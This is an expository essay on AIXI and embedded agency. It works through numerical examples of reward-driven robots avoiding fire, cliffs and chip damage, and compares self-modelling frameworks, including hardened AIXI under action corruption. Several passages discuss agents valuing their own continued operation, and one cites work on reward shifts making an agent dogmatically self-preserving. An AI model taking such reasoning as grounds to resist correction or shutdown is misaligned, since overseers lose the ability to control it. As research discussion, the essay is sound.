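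This can take only a few burns. Suppose one program predicts that the reward drops at random on one step in a thousand, and another, 25 bits longer, predicts that it drops exactly when the gripper's temperature reading passes 70. Each burn has probability one in a thousand under the first program and 1 under the second, so it gives about 10 bits of evidence for the second. After three burns, the temperature program is ahead by roughly 30 to 1. AIXI could then avoid high readings without any concept of heat, grippers or injury. Later, as its models of the room improve, it can connect the readings to the stove and the stove to the person who lights it, and start to avoid burns several minutes in advance.

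More importantly, on this view, pain signals will lead AIXI to avoid dangers it has never met. Xia claims that if AIXI has received pain signals as each of eight deadly things came near, it will predict the ninth "pretty darn well". Dillon attributes this to description length, because a program in which damage to the body lowers the reward is much shorter than one that lists fire, lava, acid and sharks and makes an exception for anvils.

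Suppose, for illustration, that each separate rule about a hazard takes 20 bits and one general rule about heat, corrosion and impact takes 60. The general rule can be that short only if the program already represents the robot for other reasons, such as predicting what its camera will show. After eight hazards, the separate rules total 160 bits, so AIXI gives the general rule $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, times as much weight as the separate rules. It will therefore predict a pain signal from a ninth hazard.

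The argument works for any ninth hazard that triggers the sensors. It is weaker for hazards that don't, because two general rules fit the first eight cases equally well: the reward drops when something damages the robot, or it drops when something triggers these particular sensors. If the robot cracks a part that has no sensor and its reward stays up, only the second rule predicted this. A good predictor will therefore adopt the second rule and correctly expect no pain from damage the sensors can't detect.

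The robot may still have a reason to avoid that damage. Wyeth points out that AIXI's cameras would show its body acting, and that it would find rewards harder to get after damaging its actuators. A robot with a broken arm delivers fewer parcels, which lowers its reward even without a pain sensor. Pain sensors matter most when damage takes a long time to affect the robot's work, and early on, before AIXI has learned that a broken arm leads to fewer deliveries.

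### A fire with a prize inside

A universal agent considers every computable environment, including those in which entering a fire brings a large reward. Whether it enters to find out depends on how much weight it gives those environments and how much it could lose.

Suppose the robot earns a reward of 0.5 per step at a safe distance from the fire. Its sensors lower this to 0.4 at three metres, 0.3 at two and 0.1 at one, and it has never gone closer. A plain program continues the trend and predicts a reward of 0 inside the fire and on every later step. A prize program makes the same predictions until the robot enters the fire, then predicts a reward of 1 on every step. The prize program needs extra code to specify where the trend breaks and what happens then. If that code takes 20 bits, the prize program starts with $2^{-20}$, or about a millionth, of the plain program's weight.

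Nothing the robot sees from outside can change that ratio, because the two programs agree about everything outside. If they are the only two candidates, the probability of the prize is

$$q = \frac{2^{-20}}{1+2^{-20}} = \frac{1}{1{,}048{,}577}.$$

Let $s$ be the steady reward for staying away and $H$ the number of steps left. Staying away is worth $sH$ under either program. Going in is worth $H$ if the prize is real and 0 if it isn't, so its expected value is $qH$. The horizon $H$ appears on both sides and cancels, and staying away wins whenever

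$$s > q.$$

The same thing happens if AIXI discounts later rewards, because the sum of the discount weights then replaces $H$. A robot that earns 0.5 per step earns about half a million times as much reward by staying out of the fire. It would enter only if it ordinarily earned less than a millionth of the maximum reward.

Dillon asked where the model with a pot of gold in the lava pit comes from, and how it could outweigh every other model. AIXI includes such a model from the start, but with these numbers it has far too little weight to matter. A program that puts the prize behind the sofa also needn't be any longer than one that puts it in the fire, and checking behind the sofa doesn't hurt, so AIXI would first look in the places it can check without pain. Finding nothing there, though, would not make the prize in the fire any less likely relative to the plain program.

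### A heap of reward at the bottom of the cliff

Bensinger raises the same possibility about a cliff. AIXI might suspect that there is a large reward at the bottom and jump to find out, because its designers have taught it to fear only small, passing punishments and not an endless run of zero rewards.

This challenges an assumption in the fire example, where the plain program predicted zero reward for ever. AIXI may have no reason to predict that, since every pain it has felt so far has ended. So suppose instead that the plain program predicts a fall with $d$ steps of zero reward, after which the robot earns $s$ again. If the prize is real, jumping gains $1-s$ on each of the $H$ remaining steps. If it isn't, jumping costs $sd$. The robot jumps when

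$$q\,(1-s)\,H > (1-q)\,s\,d.$$

Now $H$ appears only on the left side, so an agent with enough time ahead of it will jump. When $s$ is 0.5 and the prize requires $b$ extra bits, the condition becomes $H > 2^b d$. The table compares a permanent loss with one that lasts ten steps, for a robot that takes ten steps a second.

| Extra bits for the prize | If the loss is permanent, the robot stays away when it earns more than | If the loss lasts ten steps, the robot jumps when it has more than this long left |
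|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.03 per step | 32 seconds |
| 10 | 0.001 per step | 17 minutes |
| 20 | 0.00000095 per step | 12 days |
| 30 | 0.00000000093 per step | 34 years |

Bensinger's worry is therefore justified for a long-lived robot that expects to recover quickly. At 20 bits, such a robot would jump if it had a month ahead of it. Dillon's confidence is justified if the robot expects a lasting loss, and experience can make it expect a longer one. A robot that has broken a wheel before and waited 1,000 steps for a repair may expect to lose at least that many steps to a fall. It would then jump only if it had more than three years ahead of it.

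Bensinger thinks the expected punishment might have to be as large as all the reward AIXI could still collect up to its horizon, and that fear of it might then dominate everything AIXI does. A punishment that large would be enough even if the heap had a probability of one half. If the probability is one in a million, a punishment about a millionth as large is enough. A robot that earns 0.5 per step and has 100 million steps left could gain at most 50 million from the heap. At those odds, an expected loss of 48 cancels out that gain, and the robot loses that much in 96 steps without reward, which take less than ten seconds.

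He also objects that the designers would be gambling on their ability to trick an excellent predictor into expecting a punishment that will never come. This is a good objection to a button that someone presses near the edge of a cliff to make the robot expect something terrible at the bottom. It is weaker for the broken wheel, because a robot with a broken wheel really does stop earning reward.

All these results depend on the limits on reward. If rewards had no upper limit, a program could put a reward of $10^{100}$ at the bottom of the cliff instead of 1. Writing the larger number takes perhaps ten more bits, so that reward becomes about a thousand times less likely but $10^{100}$ times larger, and AIXI jumps. In the dialogue, Xia suggests punishments that grow so steeply towards the edge that AIXI will expect an infinite one beyond it. Bensinger replies that this invites Pascal's mugging,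 a problem in which a tiny chance of an enormous payoff determines every decision, and Xia settles for a large but bounded punishment. The position of zero also matters. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, found that shifting or rescaling the rewards can turn a suicidal agent into a dogmatically self-preserving one.

The 20 bits are also an assumption, and they can change with the choice of programming language. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that the guarantee about prediction error does not extend to AIXI's behaviour, and that an unlucky or malicious choice of language can make it misbehave drastically. In a language where the prize program is one bit shorter than the plain one, the heap has a probability of two thirds. A robot that earns 0.5 per step would then jump even if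 it expected zero reward forever otherwise.

A bad prior can also make AIXI too timid. *AIXI can be arbitrarily bad*, a LessWrong discussion, describes a prior that makes AIXI almost certain it will go to Hell, where its reward is zero forever, unless it keeps printing "I am stupid". It keeps printing the phrase, so it never finds out that Hell isn't real. It risks stopping only if its present reward falls below $\varepsilon$, the small chance of something better. The robot made the same comparison at the edge of the fire. A designer who makes pain too frightening could cause a milder form of this problem, in which a robot never goes close enough to a stove to learn that most stoves are off.

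Wyeth doesn't regard the dependence on the prior as a defect. An agent that judges exploration too risky will miss the evidence that would correct it, but people can supply that evidence. Engineers could lower the robot to the bottom of the cliff on a rope and let it look around. If its reward stayed at 0.5, AIXI would discard any program that had predicted a large reward there, without having to jump.

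## The view that the agent must be able to represent itself as a physical thing

Pain signals change which actions AIXI prefers, but not which hypotheses it can consider. Yudkowsky and Bensinger think this leaves the main problem unsolved. No program in AIXI's mixture can express "this chip stores my memory", so they expect AIXI to misjudge any damage or upgrade that nobody has trained it on.

In the comments under Bensinger's *Bridge Collapse* (2014), Yudkowsky credited Hutter with coming fairly close to a clean design for an AI with unlimited computing power, but he objected to Solomonoff induction, the method of weighing programs by length that AIXI uses to learn. He wanted machines that could improve themselves without losing their goals, and such a machine needs a model of how it works before it changes itself. Demski and Garrabrant similarly want an agent to reason about itself as a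 physical system whose parts can be modified.

### A loose wheel and a cracked chip

Suppose a delivery robot that runs AIXI receives a reward of 0.8 at each junction where it turns right and 0.1 where it turns left. If a wheel comes loose, the robot drifts into a wall when it tries to turn right, and receives less reward. AIXI can learn that choosing right now leads to less reward, because its programs predict what follows from each action.

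Suppose the wheel is fine but the chip that computes the robot's choices has cracked. The robot now turns right only half the time, and its average reward falls from 0.8 to 0.45. But a right turn still earns 0.8 and a left turn 0.1. A program that predicts rewards from turns therefore remains accurate, so AIXI never learns that the crack lowered its average reward.

This matters when the robot reaches a shortcut past a furnace. The shortcut earns 1 at the first of ten junctions, but the heat cracks the chip. AIXI assumes it will turn right at the other nine, so it values the shortcut at $1 + 9 \times 0.8 = 8.2$ and the ordinary route at 8. It takes the shortcut and collects about $1 + 9 \times 0.45 = 5.05$.

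AIXI misjudges upgrades in the same way. Suppose the robot has a poor chip that picks the wrong turn one time in five, so its average reward is 0.66 per junction. If it stopped to fit a perfect chip, it would miss the reward at one junction but still earn 7.2 over all ten, instead of 6.6. AIXI assumes that it already chooses perfectly, so it expects 8 from the old chip and rejects the upgrade.

Designers who know about the furnace can put a thermometer beside the chip and lower the reward when the temperature rises. Bensinger doesn't deny that this works, but in his dialogue on LessWrong he objects that AIXI then avoids and seeks only the changes its programmers thought of, so it can't use its own intelligence to find others. He allows that the best agents of this kind might avoid destroying themselves, but he doesn't expect them to improve themselves much.

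### A scanner over the transistors

Xia, who defends AIXI in the dialogue, suggests giving it more data. Engineers could attach a scanner that reports the state of each of the machine's transistors as a 0 or a 1. With this scanner and outward-facing cameras, AIXI could learn how its computations correspond to its hardware. Xia thinks this is all anyone could want from a realistic self-model.

Bensinger answers that AIXI would keep its assumption about its later actions even if it predicted the readings perfectly, because that assumption is part of the AIXI equation. The furnace example supports him. AIXI could learn from the scanner that heat flips transistors, but a right turn would earn 0.8 whatever the scanner reported.

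Xia next suggests teaching AIXI through a long series of lessons. For example, engineers hold a magnet to fuse 32, the right arm slows down, and AIXI learns what the fuse does. Bensinger replies that AIXI won't learn much this way if the tampering makes it forget the tampering. Xia would punish AIXI for coming close to such accidents, but this again requires someone to foresee them.

Xia has a better argument. AIXI considers every computable program, so its mixture includes a simulation of a thinker who reasons exactly as Bensinger does. If that simulation predicts better than its rivals, AIXI will come to rely on it. Bensinger answers that AIXI would rely on the simulation only because it had predicted percepts well, and that a simpler program can predict them equally well without making the unusual predictions about damage. He is right about the cracked chip, because the simulated Bensinger's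 advantage is that he expects the robot to make bad turns, and AIXI doesn't score predictions about its own turns.

### Bridge hypotheses

Bensinger's remedy is to have the agent form hypotheses about how its experiences and thoughts correspond to physical things. *Building Phenomenological Bridges* illustrates this with an imaginary agent called Cai, which believes that its world is a grid of tiles changing under fixed local laws. But Cai sees colours, which a theory about tiles doesn't predict by itself, so it also needs a rule such as "the left of my view goes grey when the tile to my left is dark". This rule is a bridge hypothesis, and Cai can test and replace it like any other belief.

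Cai can also form bridge hypotheses about its own body. Suppose the body covers four tiles, and Cai thinks that either the upper-right or the lower-left tile stores the last colour it saw. If something is about to turn the upper-right tile permanently dark, Cai will misremember the colour under the first hypothesis but not under the second. Cai then has a reason to protect a particular tile, even if nobody has ever punished it for damage there.

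AIXI, by contrast, has one fixed bridge rule, which is that its experiences are whatever the program outputs. Some of its defenders reply that the programs contain more bridges than this suggests. A program that simulates a whole universe also needs a part that finds the robot's camera and reads off the picture, as Hutter assumed in his figures for locating an observer. This reply is fair for percepts, but no part of the program finds the circuits that compute the robot's actions, because the program receives those actions as input.

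*Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* calls bridge hypotheses "extremely awkward". Designers must decide how heavily to penalise a complicated bridge compared with a complicated world. Suppose theory A needs 100 bits for its physics and 30 for its bridge, while theory B needs 110 and 15. If every bit counts equally, B starts with 32 times the prior weight of A. If bridge bits count half as much, A starts with nearly six times the prior weight of B. A bridge rule that works for one brain may also fail once someone extends the brain with new hardware.

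Xia also complains that nobody has proved that agents with bridge hypotheses would do any better. Bensinger calls this "a completely reasonable worry". Several researchers have developed formal theories of agents that can think about themselves. For each theory, we can ask what the agent is and which matter someone would have to damage to stop it.

### Worlds that contain other AIXIs

AIXI's mixture contains no world with another AIXI in it. Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano found a way around this in 2015 with reflective oracles. An oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions no ordinary program can answer. A reflective oracle answers questions about machines that can consult the same oracle, such as whether a machine outputs 1 with probability greater than a given number (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, 2025).

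A machine could query the oracle about whether the machine itself outputs 1 more than half the time, and then do the opposite. The oracle avoids a paradox by answering yes or no at random with equal probability. The machine then outputs 1 exactly half the time, and at that probability the rules allow either answer.

If AIXI and its programs can all consult the oracle, the mixture can include worlds with other AIXIs. A program can even approximate some reflective oracles by making guesses that eventually stop changing, though nobody can tell when they have stopped. Wyeth and Hutter call this version of AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach, but they see a serious limitation in its assumption of unlimited computing power, which leaves unclear how the agent would treat improvements to itself.

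The agent here is a program with access to an oracle, and the theory doesn't connect that program to any matter. It still plans as if it will act perfectly later, so it would take the shortcut past the furnace.

### Agents that predict their own actions

Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, drops the assumption of perfect later actions. It keeps a weighted set of policies it might be running and shifts weight towards those that predict what it does. It then chooses

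$$a_t = \arg\max_a Q_{\xi^\zeta}(h_{<t}, a),$$

where $h_{<t}$ is the history, $\xi$ is its mixture of environments and $\zeta$ is its mixture of policies. $Q$ is the reward it expects if it takes action $a$ now and afterwards behaves as $\zeta$ predicts.

If Self-AIXI has learned that it turns at random after its chip overheats, it values the shortcut at 5.05 and avoids it. It could have learned this if the chip had overheated before and someone had repaired it. But a policy is only a rule for choosing actions, and Self-AIXI has no hypothesis about which matter carries out that rule.

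Self-AIXI also keeps its beliefs about its policy separate from those about the world. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that its chip is cracked, and that a cracked chip makes it turn left half the time, while a sound one does so once in fifty. Three left turns in a row are $25^3 = 15{,}625$ times more likely with a crack, so they should raise the probability of a crack to over 99 per cent. Self-AIXI treats those turns as evidence about its policy but not about the chip. If the crack will soon make the camera drop frames as well, Self-AIXI cannot use the turns to predict it.

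Joint AIXI can draw the connection, because each of its hypotheses predicts the whole history, actions included. After the agent chooses $a_t$, the weight of hypothesis $\nu$ is

$$w_\nu = \frac{2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(h_{<t}a_t)}{\xi_U(h_{<t}a_t)},$$

where $\xi_U$ is the universal mixture over complete histories. Hypotheses gain weight by predicting the agent's actions as well as its percepts, so three left turns can now count as evidence of a crack. But when joint AIXI plans, it again looks for the best later actions instead of using the ones it predicts. It can know that heat spoils its choices and still take the shortcut.

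Letting actions affect the weights also makes learning harder. Wyeth and Hutter consider joint AIXI in an environment where each reward, 0 or 1, copies the action. Ordinary AIXI always learns this environment. If the copying rule takes 20 bits to encode, AIXI's probability for the whole sequence of correct rewards never falls below $2^{-20}$, whatever the actions are. They prove that for some infinite sequence of actions, joint AIXI's probability falls towards zero. The predictions need not be bad at every step. If joint AIXI gives the correct reward a probability of 0.9 at 44 steps, those steps alone bring the total below 1 per cent.

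No program can generate the troublesome sequence. If one could, a slightly longer program would generate the whole history, including the copied rewards, and joint AIXI would learn it.

The problem disappears if joint AIXI normalises its predictions, rescaling the probabilities of the possible next symbols so that they add up to one. Suppose that after action 1 it gives reward 1 a probability of 0.70 and reward 0 a probability of 0.01. The missing 0.29 is the probability that the history stops. Normalising divides 0.70 by 0.71, which raises the probability of reward 1 to about 0.99. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the normalised version learns every deterministic environment whose percepts never stop, even if an adversary picks the actions. Together, the two results show that on the troublesome sequence, joint AIXI keeps giving some probability to the history stopping, rather than continuing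 to expect the wrong reward.

The failure doesn't show that joint AIXI would do badly with actions it chooses itself. Wyeth and Hutter think the success probably doesn't extend to environments that involve chance, and a robot's noisy sensors introduce chance. Joint AIXI also doesn't identify any matter as the agent, because its hypotheses represent the agent only as the actions in a string.

### Universes that include the agent

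Meulemans and colleagues, a group mostly at Google that includes Hutter, also use hypotheses that predict actions and percepts together, which they call universes. Their agents can consider universes containing agents like themselves, using either reflective oracles or a new construction, the reflective universal inductor, which is a predictor that the programs it considers can consult. If an agent initially gives some weight to the true universe, which includes the agent itself, its predictions of its percepts and its own actions converge on the truth.

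Whether this helps at the furnace depends on how the agent plans. Meulemans and colleagues define one agent that looks for the best policy over the whole future and ignores its predictions of its own behaviour, and this agent takes the shortcut. Another version chooses its next $k$ actions as well as it can and relies on its self-predictions after that. Once it has learned what heat does to its choices, it values the shortcut at 5.05 if $k$ is 1 and 7.85 if $k$ is 9, and stays away. If $k$ is 10, it assumes it will choose perfectly at all ten junctions and takes the shortcut.

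The theory also bears on one of Bensinger's main complaints about AIXI. He can see other people suffer brain damage or take drugs and draw conclusions about himself because he thinks he is the same kind of thing, but AIXI can't. A commenter on LessWrong proposed giving identical machines cameras, letting them study themselves in mirrors, and then putting them in a room together. Another commenter replied that the destruction of a twin is just another percept, and that a full model of an AIXItl is too big for AIXItl to consider. The first commenter then suggested adding a socket that would let the machines read one another's percepts. If an anvil fell on one machine, the others would read garbage from it and might conclude that they should avoid anvils.

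The agents in Meulemans and colleagues' theory can learn from a twin because a universe containing similar agents is shorter to describe. They measure the saving, up to a constant, by roughly

$$K(\pi) + K(\nu) - K(\lambda),$$

where $\pi$ is the agent's policy, $\nu$ is its surroundings and $\lambda$ is the universe containing both. Suppose the robot's policy takes 10,000 bits and its surroundings, which include another robot of the same model, take 12,000. Described separately, they take 22,000 bits. A universe that describes the shared design only once might take 12,100, a saving of 9,900. An agent that favours short universes therefore has a strong reason to think it resembles the other robot. If it sees that robot's chip crack and its turns become random, it can expect the same to happen to itself.

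But treating actions as evidence can trap the agent. A robot that has always recharged at 20 per cent battery might believe that recharging at 30 per cent would be evidence that it lives in a universe with almost no reward. It would then never try 30 per cent, so it would never find out that it was wrong. Meulemans and colleagues prove that beliefs like this can lock an agent into any fixed policy. They leave open how an agent can safely modify its own decision procedure, the ability Yudkowsky wanted most.

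The universe in this theory is a distribution over one agent's actions and percepts. A program that generates this distribution may simulate chips and wires, but nothing in the theory identifies any of them as the agent.

### Agents made of the same stuff as the world

In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) make the agent part of its environment. They first let the agent and environment share storage, so that the environment can overwrite the agent. They then have the environment carry out all the agent's computations. In the most extreme version, the agent is a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the world.

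Here, damage to the agent is clearly defined as a change to its bits. If the furnace flips a few of them, the machine keeps computing from what is left, so designers need no separate rule for bad choices. *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) applies the same idea to an agent's record of its past, which is assumed to be perfect in AIXI. When the environment can alter that record, the best behaviour in some environments has to be random.

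The designers know which bits they wrote at the start, but that doesn't tell them which bits make up the agent later, because the agent may move across the tape, like the glider in the Game of Life, until it no longer includes any of its original bits. To Wyeth and Hutter, the model seems to capture every problem of embedded agency, but it assumes so little that they aren't convinced it is a useful theory of intelligence.

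Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, think that the framework fits the real world better than the usual one, but they found a problem with agents that reason about their own future versions. Suppose an agent has to press a button once, on any day it likes. It trusts its future self to press the button tomorrow, so it sees no harm in waiting. It reasons the same way every day, so it never presses the button. In their formal model, simple ways of letting an agent trust its successors can permit this mistake.

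Infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel published in late 2021, starts from the agent's program and gives a test for whether the world is running it. Roughly, a world runs a program if its physical state would have been different had the program's output been different. A calculator showing 56 is working out 7 × 8 if it would have shown 57 had the answer been 57. An agent that is certain of the answer can't make this comparison, and would count every world as running every program. Kosoy and Appel therefore let the agent keep a range of probabilities for a program's output instead of a single probability. Kosoy gives an overview in a 2022 interview on the podcast AXRP (episode 14).

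In this theory, the agent is its source code, and a blow stops the agent if the world no longer runs that code. This is close to what a designer would want, but this rough version of the test still doesn't pick out a body. The robot's tyre tracks also depend on the program's output, since they would have curved the other way if the program had output a left turn. Yet the tracks aren't part of the robot's body, because someone can mop them up without harming it.

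### Knowing what one is and knowing where one is

Suppose two identical robots stand in identical bays and face each other, and engineers are about to unplug the one on the left. Each robot has a perfect description of the room and knows that both machines run its program, but neither can tell whether it is the one on the left. Waving an arm doesn't help, because the other robot does the same at the same moment. The missing fact takes only one bit to write down, and pointing to a body often takes few bits, but neither robot has any evidence about which one it is. A sign reading "LEFT", visible to only one of them, would provide that evidence.

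Even then, the robot might not know where its computing happens. A processor in its head and a processor in a cabinet down the hall would produce the same percepts and actions until something happened to one of them. The robot could learn which one it runs on if interference with that processor changed its actions, which is the starting point of Wyeth's own proposal. A thermometer wired to the right processor would also help, and designers could connect one without giving the robot any theory of itself. An agent that can represent itself as a physical thing can ask where its computing happens, but it still needs evidence to answer.

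### People who believed in souls

A commenter on the LessWrong dialogue argued, much as Hutter did about souls, that many people think of their minds as separate from their bodies and still learn from what happens to others. Someone replied that AIXI's structure forces it to believe that it is separate from the world, which may not be true of people.

In a comment on Bensinger's essay, V_V argued that people start out with an intuitive belief that the mind is separate from the body and can revise it as evidence comes in. Even those who say they believe in souls act as if drugs, injury and illness can change how a person thinks. V_V meant this as a defence of agents that begin with the wrong picture, but these people can predict their own bad decisions and AIXI cannot. Someone who believes in souls may still hand over the car keys before drinking, because they expect to make worse choices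 later. AIXI would keep the keys, for the same reason that it takes the shortcut past the furnace. Centuries of belief in souls suggest that a false theory of the mind can be fairly harmless, but only for agents that can make such predictions.

Bensinger thinks people avoid dropping anvils on their heads partly because they can reason about themselves as physical things. One reader replied that this kind of mistake would have maimed or killed their own children long ago if the parents hadn't taken precautions and watched them. Bensinger accepted the point. He wrote that his criticism would be very wrong if AIXI could start without an idea of death and later acquire one, and that the key question was whether AIXI "ever grows up into a consistently rational agent".

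## The view that the agent can infer its body from interference with its actions

Wyeth based the main proposal of his 2024 post on the idea that an agent can find where its computation happens by noticing when interference changes its actions. People can discover that thinking is physical in a similar way, because an electrode in the brain changes how a person behaves. Wyeth and Hutter disagreed for some time about whether AIXI could make the same discovery, until they realized they meant slightly different versions of AIXI.

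### Actions AIXI would not have chosen

AIXI is defined as the policy that collects the most expected reward from the first step onwards. This determines what AIXI does after any history that its own choices could produce. But if AIXI always turns right at the first step, the definition doesn't determine what it does after a left turn, because behaving badly in a situation it never reaches doesn't lower its expected reward. Wyeth and Hutter mention in a footnote that even the step-by-step formula for AIXI's choices may not apply to such histories, which researchers call off-policy. Off-policy histories would hardly matter if the hardware always carried out AIXI's choices, but a magnet held near a chip can produce one.

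One way to fill the gap is to have AIXI optimise afresh from whatever has happened:

$$\pi^{\text{AIXI}}(\cdot \mid ae_{<t}) := \arg\max_\pi V^\pi_\xi(ae_{<t}),$$

where $ae_{<t}$ records what the body did and what the agent perceived. Wyeth compares this to watching from an armchair while a friend plays a video game badly, then taking over the controller. The friend's moves show how the game responds, but the fact that they were bad moves reveals nothing about its rules. If engineers disturb the chips and the robot makes ten bad turns, this version of AIXI treats them as someone else's poor play and expects to play well from now on.

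The other version uses the fact that AIXI can work out what it would have done. Once a fixed rule breaks ties between equally good actions, $\pi^{\text{AIXI}}$ gives exactly one action for each history, so the agent can reconstruct its choices from its percepts alone:

$$a^*(e)_t := \pi^{\text{AIXI}}(a^*(e)_{<t}\,e_{<t}).$$

It computes its first action, combines that with the first percept to compute the second, and continues to the present. Then it acts on the reconstructed history:

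$$\pi^{\text{AIXI}}_{\text{off}}(ae_{<t}) := \pi^{\text{AIXI}}(a^*(e)_{<t}\,e_{<t}).$$

In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth (2025) named this agent hardened AIXI, after the practice of hardening electronics against radiation, and credited the invention to himself and Hutter.

Hardened AIXI ignores the record of what its body did and relies on its percepts. If the agent computes a right turn but a magnet makes the robot turn left, the camera shows a left turn and the reward is 0.1. The unhardened agent's history reads "left, saw left, 0.1", while the hardened agent's reads "right, saw left, 0.1". Both can learn that left turns bring low reward, but only the hardened agent can learn that choosing right sometimes results in a left turn.

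Wyeth estimates that after $t$ steps, reconstructing the actions makes the calculation take about $t$ times as long to settle. This doesn't make AIXI harder to approximate in principle, because the first reconstructed action eventually settles, then the second, and so on.

### Moving the interference into the world

Wyeth uses the term action corruption for cases in which the body performs a different action from the one the agent computed. He describes the interference with a function $f$, which gives the probability that the body performs $a'_t$ when the agent has computed $a_t$. This probability can also depend on earlier percepts and on what the body did before. Applying $f$ to a policy $\pi$ gives the corrupted policy:

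$$(f\circ\pi)(a'_t \mid a'e_{<t}) := \sum_{a_t} f(a'_t \mid a'_{<t}a_t, e_{<t})\;\pi(a_t \mid a'e_{<t}).$$

To find the chance of a left turn, we take each action the agent might compute, multiply its probability by the chance that interference turns it into a left turn, and add the results.

We can also treat $f$ as part of the world. The extended environment $\mu_f$ receives the computed actions, corrupts them, and then responds as the original environment $\mu$ would:

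$$\mu_f(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}) := \sum_{a'_{1:t}} \mu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a'_{1:t}) \prod_{i=1}^{t} f(a'_i \mid a'_{<i}a_i, e_{<i}).$$

In Wyeth's comparison, the friend now sits in another room and sometimes hacks the controller's signal. To the player, this looks like a game whose buttons sometimes misfire. AIXI can learn such a game because $\mu_f$ belongs to $\mathcal{M}$ whenever $\mu$ and $f$ are computable.

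Wyeth's theorem connects the two descriptions. If $\mu^\pi$ is the probability of a history when policy $\pi$ interacts with environment $\mu$, then

$$\sum_{a'_{1:t}} \mu^{f\circ\pi^{\text{AIXI}}_{\text{off}}}(a'e_{1:t}) = (\mu_f)^{\pi^{\text{AIXI}}}(a^*(e)e_{1:t}).$$

A corrupted hardened AIXI in the original world receives any given sequence of percepts with the same probability as an uncorrupted AIXI in the extended world.

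The proof is short. On the left, the probability of a history is the probability that $\mu$ produces the percepts, multiplied by the probability that the corrupted policy produces each action. Hardened AIXI computes only one action at step $i$, which is $a^*(e)_i$, so the sum inside the corrupted policy has a single term. This leaves

$$\mu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a'_{1:t})\prod_{i=1}^{t} f(a'_i \mid a'_{<i}\,a^*(e)_i, e_{<i}).$$

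Summing this over everything the body might have done gives $\mu_f(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a^*(e)_{1:t})$, by the definition of $\mu_f$. The right-hand side equals the same probability, because the uncorrupted AIXI is certain to choose $a^*(e)$ when it receives these percepts. The argument fails for the unhardened agent because its computed action at each step can depend on what its body did earlier, so it can differ between terms of the sum.

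Percepts include rewards, so the expected rewards are also equal:

$$V^{f\circ\pi^{\text{AIXI}}_{\text{off}}}_\mu = V^{\pi^{\text{AIXI}}}_{\mu_f}.$$

Wyeth interprets this as showing that hardened AIXI deals optimally with computable corruption, meaning as well as AIXI deals with any other unfamiliar environment. It may still learn slowly, and a bad choice of programming language can still mislead it. But the interference need not add much to what it has to learn. The extended environment's description is at most $K(f \mid \mu)$ bits longer than the original's, plus a constant. If $\mu$ already contains the physics of magnets and silicon, describing $f$ may take little more than the location of a chip.

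The function $f$ also doesn't have to contain AIXI's reasoning, because it takes the computed action as input. A hypothesis in $\mathcal{M}$ can therefore represent a magnet near the chip changing what happens to AIXI's choices, even though no hypothesis in $\mathcal{M}$ can represent the chip computing them.

The theorem comes from a forum post. Wyeth says he writes posts partly to change his own mind, while he tries to stand by the main claims in his papers for ten years. But readers can check this proof themselves.

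Wyeth adds a corollary for an agent that can see itself in a mirror. Suppose each percept contains an image of the action, $im(a')$, from which the agent can recover exactly what its body did. Only one sequence of actions is then consistent with the percepts, so the sum disappears:

$$\mu^{f\circ\pi^{\text{AIXI}}_{\text{off}}}(im^{-1}(e)\,e_{1:t}) = (\mu_f)^{\pi^{\text{AIXI}}}(a^*(e)e_{1:t}).$$

The agent can now compare the action it computed with the action it saw its body take, and look for whatever was happening nearby when the two differed.

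### A magnet and two chips

The robot has one chip in its head and another in a cabinet down the hall. The cabinet chip computes the robot's turns. At each step the robot turns left or right, and a camera shows which way it went. Engineers hold a magnet near the head chip for ten steps, and every turn matches the one hardened AIXI computed. They then hold the magnet near the cabinet chip for another ten, and nine of the turns are the opposite of what hardened AIXI computed.

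The table lists three programs that AIXI might use to explain this. Each includes the room's ordinary physics and predicts that a turn will go wrong by accident once in a thousand steps. The second column gives an illustrative number of bits for what each program adds to this. The third shows how many bits of weight the program loses by predicting the 20 turns imperfectly.

| What the program adds | Extra length in bits | Bits lost on the 20 turns | Total |
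|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 89.7 | 89.7 |
| A magnet near either chip reverses nine turns in ten | 15 | 37.9 | 52.9 |
| A magnet near the cabinet chip reverses nine turns in ten | 20 | 4.7 | 24.7 |

The first program loses about 10 bits on each reversed turn, because it gave that turn a probability of one in a thousand. The second program predicts poorly on the ten turns when the magnet was near the head chip. The third ends up 28 bits ahead of the second, so AIXI gives it about 300 million times as much weight.

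The unhardened agent would draw the opposite conclusion from the same test. It records whatever turn its body makes as its own action, so the camera always shows the turn it recorded. The third program predicts a mismatch nine times in ten near the cabinet chip, but none occurs, so it falls another 33 bits behind the first program, for a total of 53. The agent therefore becomes even more confident that magnets don't affect its choices.

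How hardened AIXI uses this knowledge depends on the reward. Suppose a right turn earns 0.8 and a left turn 0.1, as they did for the delivery robot. Near the magnet, computing "right" earns only $0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.17$ on average. But the agent has learned that the magnet reverses its turns, so it can compute "left" and earn 0.73. A magnet that reversed every turn would not reduce its reward at all. Interference that made the turns random would lower its average reward to 0.45, whatever it computed. So AIXI has a reason to avoid interference only when the interference lowers its reward.

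The furnace causes the kind of interference that lowers reward, since its heat makes later turns random. Once hardened AIXI has learned this, it expects less reward from the shortcut than from the ordinary route, so it avoids the shortcut.

### From the magnet to the anvil

The engineers design harmless tampering to be temporary. AIXI has seen its turns go wrong near the magnet and then work again once the engineers removed it, so it might expect to recover from being hit by an anvil too. To predict lasting harm, it also has to know that anvils crush things and that the damage is permanent.

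Wyeth therefore wants engineers to expose AIXI to data about the outside world and tamper with its hardware, without destroying anything, before they give it powerful actuators. AIXI can learn from the data what anvils do to cups and boxes, and from the tampering which box affects its actions. A program that combines these lessons needs little extra code, and it predicts a serious risk that dropping an anvil on the cabinet would permanently interfere with AIXI's actions, perhaps leaving it with zero reward forever.

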